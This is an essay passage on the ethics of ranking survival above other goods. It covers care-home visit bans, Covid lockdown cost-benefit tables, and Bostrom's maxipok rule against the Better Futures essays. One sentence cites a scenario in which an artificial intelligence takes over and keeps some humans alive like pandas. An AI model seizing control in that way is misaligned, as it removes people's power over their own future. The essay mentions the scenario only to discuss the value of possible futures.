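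Huemer's solution is to give every reason a finite weight. If the certainty of breaking a promise counts against an action with weight W, a chance p of breaking it counts with weight p × W. The troubled manager already reasons this way. Rights and promises can still weigh a great deal, but a large enough benefit will always outweigh them.

### Two ways to keep the priority

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, reply that a defender of absolute priorities can use orthodox expected utility theory. As Martin Smith describes their strategy, each additional lesser harm, such as a headache, counts for less than the one before. The same device kept the oyster's total below Haydn's. No number of headaches is then as bad as a death. But death has a finite weight, so relieving a headache can be worth a small enough risk of death.

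Suppose that visits to all 200 residents of the care home are worth 0.4 of a life, and that no amount of company is worth more than 0.5. Then no amount of company justifies a certain death. But if banning visits would save only one life every ten years, or 0.1 of a life a year, the planner allows the visits. Company now affects the choice, and all four axioms hold.

This solution runs into a problem when the planner takes charge of a hundred such homes. The ban would then save ten lives a year. Visits would bring a hundred times as much company, but all that company would still be worth no more than 0.5 of a life. The planner therefore bans visits in every home, even though no resident's risk or loneliness has changed. Martin Smith objects that this approach places different value on the wellbeing of different people, and here it gives almost no value to the wellbeing of the people counted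 last.

Smith prefers to keep the list of utilities and let the agent ignore some risks. He first considers ignoring every outcome whose probability is below a threshold. Suppose a friend has a headache, and one pill in a pile of ten million is poisoned, while the rest are painkillers. With a threshold of one in five million, the agent may hand over a pill at random. If ten pills are poisoned, the answer depends on how the agent describes the outcomes. "My friend takes a poisoned pill" has a probability of one in a million, which is too high to ignore. But "my friend takes this particular poisoned pill" has a probability of one in ten million, so the agent could ignore all ten such outcomes. It would also have to ignore every outcome in which the friend takes a particular painkiller, since each is just as unlikely, leaving no outcomes to compare.

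His solution is to judge a risk by how much explanation the outcome would need, instead of by its probability. If a sober driver in a sound car has a fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy, something unusual must have happened, so the agent may ignore the risk and fetch the painkillers. If the agent picks a pill at random and it turns out to be poisoned, nothing needs explaining, so the agent must take that risk seriously even if only one pill in a billion is poisoned.

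This lets company count again in many small decisions. A planner using Smith's rule could let a resident play the piano without worrying that the lid might fall on her and start a fatal infection. But the rule probably wouldn't restore visits. If a frail woman of ninety catches a winter virus from a visitor, nobody needs a special explanation, so the risk counts and survival comes first again. Smith also admits that some likely outcomes could be abnormal in his sense, and that ignoring them would be troubling. He suggests stricter thresholds when the stakes are high.

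### A chain of small steps

This kind of superiority has a surprising consequence even without risk. Suppose Mrs Evans thinks that ten years with a weekly visit from her daughter are better than any number of years with no visits. Between these are years with 51 visits, 50 visits and so on down to one. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz have studied an argument that somewhere in this sequence, one kind of year must be superior in this way to the next, which has just one visit fewer.

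Knutsson (2016) explains the argument using bad things such as torture and mild discomfort, but it works in the same way for good ones:

1. Move down the line until you reach the first kind of year that can't match some fixed number of years with 52 visits, however many there are of it. Suppose these are years with 20 visits, and the fixed number is ten.
2. Years with 21 visits come earlier on the line, so enough of them are at least as good as those ten years. Suppose 300 are enough.
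3. The ten years are better than any number of years with 20 visits.
4. So 300 years with 21 visits are better than any number of years with 20 visits, even a million.

It is hard to believe that one visit a year can make so much difference. Arrhenius treats this as a reason to reject the original superiority, but Rabinowicz isn't worried. The difference can be small if further years add less and less value. Suppose the total value of years with 21 visits approaches 100 as they accumulate, and the total for years with 20 visits approaches 99. Enough years with 21 visits will then be better than any number of years with 20, but only slightly.

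The philosopher Erik Carlson replies that calling each step small in value already assumes that no kind of year is superior to its neighbour. On a theory he proposes, a very good life needs several kinds of good, such as friendship, knowledge and freedom, and a step that adds a new kind needn't be small. For Mrs Evans, the important step might be from no visits to one, since seeing her daughter once a year is very different from never seeing her again. This is plausible, but smaller steps could be added between no visits and one, such as a wave through the window, a one-minute visit and a ten-minute visit.

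Elliott Thornley argues that rejecting superiority doesn't remove the problem. His paper describes a dilemma for lexical and Archimedean theories about which populations are better than others. A theory that makes some good lives lexically better than others implies either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or that a great many populations are incomparable. An Archimedean theory, on which enough of a lesser good always outweighs a greater one, leads to a similar dilemma.

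*Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* (Thornley 2022) gives an example of such a jump. Some theories set a single level above which an extra life makes the world better and below which it makes the world worse. Removing one gumdrop's worth of pleasure from a life just above that level, and adding one hangnail's worth of pain, can put it just below. On these theories, enough lives just above the level are better than any population of wonderful lives, while enough lives just below it are worse than any population of awful ones. A theory with a constant exchange rate can therefore also turn a tiny difference into an enormous one. A jump may be less surprising where lives change from good to bad than between two good lives, but the sequence argument is a weaker objection to superiority if rival theories have jumps too.

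### Leaving some comparisons open

The second step of the argument about Mrs Evans's years assumes completeness. Years with 21 visits may be neither worse than the ten years with 52 nor at least as good, because the two may be incomparable. Without completeness, the argument shows only that some number of years of one kind is not worse than any number of years of the next kind, which is easier to accept.

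McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) report in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found completeness "very dubious". Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that a set of utility functions can represent preferences that satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness. The agent ranks A at least as high as B if and only if every function in the set does. McCarthy and colleagues prove a more general result for agents who give up continuity as well.

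The troubled manager needs only a simple set of functions. She couldn't say which policy was better when the visits caused between three and six extra deaths a year, so her set includes a function for every value of a year of visits from three lives to six. For each end of this range, the table shows the value of the visits minus the number of extra deaths.

| Extra deaths a year from visits | Visits worth 3 lives | Visits worth 6 lives | The manager prefers |
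|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.9 | +5.9 | The visits |
| 1 | +2 | +5 | The visits |
| 4.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | Neither |
| 10 | −7 | −4 | The ban |

Unlike the new planner, she chooses on the basis of company whenever the risk is small, and her preferences are never circular. Her range also explains why the summer party didn't settle the choice. If the party is worth a tenth of a life, every function in her range ranks visits with the party above visits without it. But at 4.5 extra deaths, the scores with the party are −1.4 and +1.6, so she still prefers neither the visits nor the ban.

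This is the small-improvement argument, which philosophers use to show that two options aren't equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Luce published a version for preferences in 1958 and attributed it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied it to a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Critics reply that one career may be better, or the two may be equal, but that "better" is too vague for there to be a fact about which is true. Chang thinks the options can be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par", as Mozart and Michelangelo may be in creativity. The manager's set of functions can fit any of these explanations, because it records only which comparisons she is prepared to make.

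Thornley uses a similar idea in his Imprecise Exchange Rates View. He observes that there is often no precise truth about whether some bad thing is worth undergoing for some good, and he argues that this explains why some lives, and some populations, are incomparable. The width of the range matters, because if the manager's functions valued the visits at every amount from almost nothing to millions of lives, she would prefer a policy only if it was at least as good for both survival and company. She would have no preference in any real conflict between them.

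### Whether the manager can be led into a loss

An agent with incomplete preferences may seem open to the kind of exploitation that cost the stamp collector thirty cents. Suppose the visits cause 4.5 extra deaths a year, and the manager has arranged visits with a summer party. An official proposes the ban instead. The manager doesn't think the ban is worse, so she accepts. A month later he proposes visits without a party. She doesn't think those are worse than the ban, so she accepts. She now has visits without the party, which she considers worse than what she started with.

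The stamp collector preferred each stamp she was offered to the one she had, so her preferences led her into the loss. The manager, by contrast, had no preference for either change and could have refused both, so her preferences allowed the loss but didn't require it.

A critic can object that rational preferences shouldn't even allow an agent to trade her way to something worse than she started with. The agent can meet this objection by adopting a rule never to accept an option worse than one she has given up. When the official proposes visits without a party, she remembers that she gave up visits with one, so she stays with the ban. The rule never makes her choose something she considers worse, since she doesn't think the ban is worse than visits without a party.

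The rule makes her choice depend on the past. Another manager with the same preferences, who had never been offered a party, could accept the visits that she must refuse. Their preferences leave both of them free to choose either policy, so it is hard to see what is wrong with basing the choice on the past, though it looks irrational if only the future should matter. If she knew both proposals in advance, she could also avoid the loss without such a rule, by choosing a plan that didn't end with the visits without a party and keeping to it.

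A rule like this wouldn't help a planner that ignored survival differences below 0.05 points. Once it had considered monthly, weekly and daily visits, it would judge each worse than one of the others and have no policy left to accept. The manager, by contrast, always has at least one option that isn't worse than any of the rest.

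## Public policies that put survival first

In the spring of 2020, many governments applied the planner's care-home policy to whole countries. They told people to keep away from friends and relatives so that fewer would die of Covid-19, and many closed real care homes to visitors. Some critics concluded that society now valued only survival. People who want to protect humanity from extinction face a similar suspicion, because they might secure a long future without asking what life in it would be like.

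### Agamben's charge

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben made the best-known version of the accusation. In February 2020 he called the epidemic an invention that gave governments a pretext for emergency powers. After an outcry, he wrote in "Clarifications" that his society no longer believed in anything but "bare life", his term for biological existence without the social and political life that people build on it. He said Italians would sacrifice almost everything to avoid falling ill, including their work and even their friendships. He asked what would become of human relationships in a country that got used to this, and what a society is if survival is its only value. In April, in "A Question", he asked how people could have let their loved ones die alone and go without a funeral.

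Agamben infers that Italians valued only survival from what they gave up. But giving up one good for another shows only that a person prefers the amount gained to the amount lost. The troubled manager cares a great deal about company, and she too would ban visits if they caused ten extra deaths a year. To show that Italians valued only survival, Agamben would have to show that they would have given up their friends for any reduction in risk, however small.

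The danger of the virus therefore matters to Agamben's argument. According to Adam Kotsko's translation, which Holmes (2020) posted to a mailing list, Agamben thought the problem was to ask about the disease's ethical and political consequences, not to give opinions on how grave it was. He can't separate the two so easily. Most people would stay away from their father for three months to lower his risk of death from 5% to 1%. But if a woman did so to lower the risk from five in a million to one in a million, we might well wonder what she thought his life was for.

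The Hedgehog Review (2020) published a reply arguing that Agamben had jumped to his conclusions and was repeating what he had long said about governments in general. The Polis Project's *Coronavirus, naked life and the importance of Giorgio Agamben* reads him more sympathetically, as a writer concerned with everyday human relations who did not dismiss the reality of the virus. Both could be right, since he may have reached his diagnosis too early and still asked a good question about what people would get used to.

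### Staying away out of love

The philosopher Anastasia Berg (2020), replying to Agamben in *Giorgio Agamben's Coronavirus Cluelessness*, denies that people were making these sacrifices for their own mere survival. In her view, they gave up company for a time because they loved people who were at risk, and because sharing life with those people was a large part of the normal life that Agamben accused them of abandoning.

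Her reply works well against the idea that everyone was trying to protect their own life. A healthy twenty-year-old student ran very little risk from the virus, so an agent that valued only its own survival would have kept seeing friends, at least where there was no fine for doing so. But many students stayed home to avoid infecting their grandparents.

Berg's reply is weaker against a society of people who, like the doctor in the care home, want everyone to survive and give no weight to anything else. Loving a grandmother normally includes caring about what she wants. If she says she is 88 and would rather take the risk and see her family, a grandson who answers only with mortality figures is treating her as the doctor treats Mrs Evans. He may be right to stay away, because she could infect her neighbours, but he should still count her wish as a reason to visit.

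The public's motives also don't settle what the rules were for, since the rules applied to loving and indifferent people alike. We can learn more from what governments allowed when no life was at stake. In March 2020 the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services told nursing homes to stop nearly all visits, but made an exception for compassionate care, such as when a resident was dying. The care-home planner would not have made that exception, so even the agency's strict policy gave some weight to something besides survival.

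### Care homes without visitors

The Netherlands closed its nursing homes to visitors in March 2020. *The Impact of COVID-19 Measures on Well-Being of Older Long-Term Care Facility Residents in the Netherlands* (Van der Roest, Prins and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey of residents, relatives and staff taken some weeks into the ban. The survey found widespread loneliness and depression, and reports that residents' mood and behaviour had got worse. Residents were also losing neighbours and activities, so some of this distress may have come from the epidemic itself. A survey taken during the ban can't separate these causes.

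In May 2020, 26 Dutch nursing homes began to let visitors back in under strict rules. *Allowing Visitors Back in the Nursing Home During the COVID-19 Crisis* (Verbeek, Gerritsen and colleagues, 2020) reported that the visits improved wellbeing and that none of the homes had new infections in the first weeks. This was encouraging, but the sample was small. Even if each home had independently run an 11% risk of an outbreak, the chance of seeing none would have been about 5%. Infections were also falling across the country, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of opening homes at the height of a winter wave.

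Neither study measures how many deaths the bans prevented, or how many they caused if isolation shortens life. A government that cared only about survival would have needed both figures.

The residents also had less time than other people to make up for what they missed. A student who gave up three months of company could expect decades more of it, but for a resident with two years to live, three months was an eighth of the time she had left. The defence that people were giving up company now to have it later was therefore weakest for these residents, who lived under the strictest rules.

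### Lives and wellbeing on one scale

Governments could have compared these losses openly. In April 2020, during the first British lockdown, Layard, Clark and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to do so in *When to Release the Lockdown?* They measured losses in wellbeing-years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The WELLBY resembles the QALY but covers much more than health. Average life satisfaction in the UK was about 7.5, so they counted each lost year of life as 7.5 WELLBYs.

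They then compared ending the lockdown on the first of each month with ending it a month later. On advice from the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, they assumed that about 150,000 people would die if it ended on 1 May. They assumed at most 5,000 deaths if it ended on 1 September, by which time the country could have a good system of testing and tracing. A straight line between the two means that each extra month saves about 35,000 lives. They supposed that each of these people would have lived another six years, so a month of lockdown saves

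35,000 × 6 × 7.5 = 1,575,000 WELLBYs.

Lost income counts on the same scale. Ending the lockdown on 1 May instead of 1 June would save 3.7% of a year's national income. Studies suggest that 1% more income raises life satisfaction by about 0.002 points, so across 65 million people the gain is 3.7 × 0.002 × 65 million, or about 480,000 WELLBYs. A person who is unemployed for a year loses 0.7 WELLBYs, and other people, who become more afraid for their own jobs, lose another 2.1.

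| Effect of release, in units of 10,000 WELLBYs | 1 May | 1 June | 1 July | 1 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 48 | 66 | 86 | 103 |
| Less unemployment | 79 | 82 | 84 | 86 |
| Better mental health | 20 | 23 | 26 | 30 |
| More confidence in government | 9 | 13 | 22 | 32 |
| More schooling | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| More Covid-19 deaths | −158 | −158 | −158 | −158 |
| More traffic, accidents and pollution | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
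| Total | −27 | 1 | 33 | 63 |

Layard and colleagues concluded that their assumptions favoured ending the lockdown around mid-June. They called the numbers purely illustrative and invited readers to substitute their own.

The loss from deaths is the same in every column, while the goods in the first five rows change from month to month. A survival-only agent gives those goods zero weight. If it counted only deaths from Covid-19, it would continue the lockdown through every month in the table. If it counted all deaths, it would have to ask whether the lockdown was causing some of them. In one week of April there were about 2,300 more deaths from other causes than usual. Layard and colleagues couldn't tell whether the lockdown was responsible or people were avoiding hospitals for fear of infection, so they left these deaths out.

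The result depends above all on how much a death counts. A footnote in the paper cites evidence that people consider life not worth living at a satisfaction of 2, which would make an added year worth 5.5 WELLBYs instead of 7.5. With the rest of the table unchanged, the total for 1 May would then rise from −27 to about +15, meaning the lockdown should have ended at once. The paper keeps 7.5 to give enough weight to the loss from death, which is a moral choice rather than a measurement.

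The number of years lost matters almost as much. If the people who died would have lived another five years instead of six, the total for 1 May would rise by 26, to just about zero. (The paper gives the rise as 35, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

Layard and colleagues also value life highly relative to money. Their assumptions imply that society should be willing to pay £750,000 for a year of life. That is 30 times the cut-off they give for NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service: £25,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). At £25,000, preventing 250,000 deaths would have been worth less than 2% of a year's national income, and the lockdown would never have been worth its cost. They infer from public support for the lockdown that the official figure is too low. But people may support a policy without knowing what it costs, especially while the government is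 paying most of their wages. In *Miles Kimball's Discussion of "When to Release the Lockdown"*, Kimball praises their transparency but also commends a discussion by Paul Frijters, who argued that they had been too favourable to lockdowns.

A care home can't use the table to decide whether to readmit visitors. Layard and colleagues assumed that old and vulnerable people would go on isolating themselves after the lockdown ended, so they didn't count an end to that isolation among the benefits of release. They could have included it with the same method, by estimating how much life satisfaction residents lost without visits. A government could then have compared that loss with the deaths that visits caused, as the troubled manager does.

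### Bostrom's acceptable outcome

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good on the largest scale should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule "maxipok".

The rule has the same form as the utility function for a single resident, with 1 for an OK outcome and 0 for any other, but survival alone doesn't make an outcome OK. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He described four kinds of catastrophe. A "bang" is extinction in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life goes on but humanity never develops much further. In a "shriek", it reaches a far more advanced stage but attains only a narrow part of what was possible and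 desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value and can't get it back.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a possible outcome in which an artificial intelligence takes over and creates a nearly worthless future, but keeps some humans alive as we keep giant pandas. An agent that cared only about the survival of the species would be content with that outcome, or with a crunch. Bostrom's rule gives both a 0.

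In his account, even extinction is bad only if being alive is no worse than being dead, so the value of survival depends on what life is like. His definition of a bang assumes that this condition holds. He writes that if it really were better not to exist, collective suicide would not count as an existential disaster.

Bostrom's rule does resemble the planner's in one way, because under both, improving an outcome that is already OK counts for nothing. A person who strictly followed Bostrom's rule would have no reason to prefer a wonderful future to one that barely avoided catastrophe.

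### Multiplying chance by quality

The *Better Futures* essays of 2025, by MacAskill and others, start from this gap. As before, their model multiplies the chance of surviving (S) by the expected quality of the future given survival (F). F is now measured on a scale where 1 is about the best feasible future. For illustration, MacAskill sets S at 0.8 and F at 0.1.

| | S | F | S × F | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
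| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Survival becomes certain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Quality rises to 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Raising quality to 0.3 does eight times as much good as removing every risk to survival. Raising it to just 0.125 would do as much good as removing every risk. From this starting point, one percentage point of quality is worth eight points of survival, because each gain is multiplied by the other factor.

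The conclusion depends on the belief that the future will probably fall far short of the best. If someone expects a surviving humanity to achieve 90% of what is possible, making survival certain adds 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, while perfecting the quality adds only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so survival offers more room for improvement. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, gives a range of estimates they find reasonable. Across that range, the shortfall in quality is between 1.9 and 9,801 times as large a problem as the risk to survival, which shows how uncertain F is.

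The common-sense reluctance to risk extinction gives only weak support to a high value for F. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people with hardly any suffering. Their own common-sense intuition is that no future is so good that we should give up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0, this preference implies only that the utopia is worth more than a thousandth as much as the best future, so it could still be worth only 1% as much.

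MacAskill and Trammell add that worlds in danger of extinction may be bad in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a quality of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a quality of 1% and a 38% risk. The average quality is 10%. But if someone's work turns out to have prevented a catastrophe, the world was probably badly run, with a chance of 38/(38 + 2), or 95%. The expected quality of the future she saved is then

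0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%,

about a fifth of what she would have thought. They accept that the correlation could run the other way in some cases, since whatever makes a technology dangerous might also make a good future better.

The model also assumes that F is positive. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a critic argues that future people will probably be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. If F is 0, a better chance of survival adds no value, and if F is −0.1, raising S from 0.8 to 1 lowers the expected value by 0.02. Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, replies that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring.

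### A safer but worse world

MacAskill and Assadi argue that strictly following Bostrom's rule could do harm. In their example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0, but it would also make all future civilisation 5% less valuable by making authoritarian control permanent. Someone who follows the rule would support this government.

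They divide the effect of any action into two parts. If P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future when we do avoid it, the gain from an action is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀),

where 0 marks the value without the action and 1 the value with it. Setting K₀ to 1, the world government gains 0.01 × 1 from greater safety and loses 1 × 0.05 from a worse future, a net loss of 0.04. It would break even only if the risk it removed were 5%.

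Bostrom's rule would still give good advice if the second part of the formula hardly ever mattered. MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption behind this "Dichotomy". It holds that nearly all possible futures are either almost worthless or very good, and that nothing we do can produce anything in between. One argument for it is that any decent society will eventually work out what is best and do it. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Different groups might also divide the universe, and if half went to people who used it superbly and half to people who wasted it, the future's value would lie in between.

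Readers of *Against Maxipok*, the summary of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, made several objections. One argues that Bostrom offered a rule of thumb, so a single case in which it goes wrong doesn't refute it, and that we should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might actually use. The same critic proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most of the values or institutions that could become permanent and lead us away from the best futures would make us lose more than 90% of what we could have had. They would then be existential catastrophes themselves, and preventing them would already be part of following Bostrom's rule.

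This objection saves the rule by counting more outcomes as catastrophes, which makes the rule even less like one that an agent who cares only about survival would follow. It doesn't help with the world government, where the loss is 5% rather than 90%.

### When survival should still come first

Even if a problem is large, people may not be able to do much about it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and because of it he is confident only that the two aims are of roughly similar importance. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, work on quality is worth as much as work on survival only if it raises F by at least an eighth as many percentage points as the same effort would raise S. If we can't tell whether an intervention will make the distant future better or worse, its expected effect may be close to zero, and we should spend the money on survival.

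Survival also has some practical advantages as a policy goal. A single country can stockpile protective equipment or build bunkers, while new rules on who may settle space would probably need international agreement. Another reader of the summary notes that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last. But most people already want to stay alive and will pay for it, so a donor's money may make more difference to the quality of the future, which hardly anyone is working on.

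The best reason to put survival first is that later generations can improve a bad future only if they exist. Suppose quality stands at 0.1, but later generations have an even chance of raising it to 0.9 whatever we do. F is then 0.5, and with a 0.8 chance of survival the expected value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Making survival certain adds 0.10. Raising the starting quality to 0.3 instead matters only if later generations fail to improve it, so F rises to 0.6 and the expected value rises by 0.08. In this case, ensuring survival adds more because it preserves both what we have already achieved and later generations' chance to do better.

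This gives survival priority only as a means, and only if later generations will be free to change things. They would not be free under a permanent dictatorship, even if it kept everyone alive. MacAskill therefore recommends aiming for "viatopia", his term for a state in which society can guide itself towards the best futures without yet having to know what they are. He suggests that existential risk would be very low in such a state, but also that many moral views could flourish and people would reflect carefully before making major decisions. Someone who wants humanity to survive so that it can choose its future has a reason to reject the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example, even though it offers the best chance of survival.
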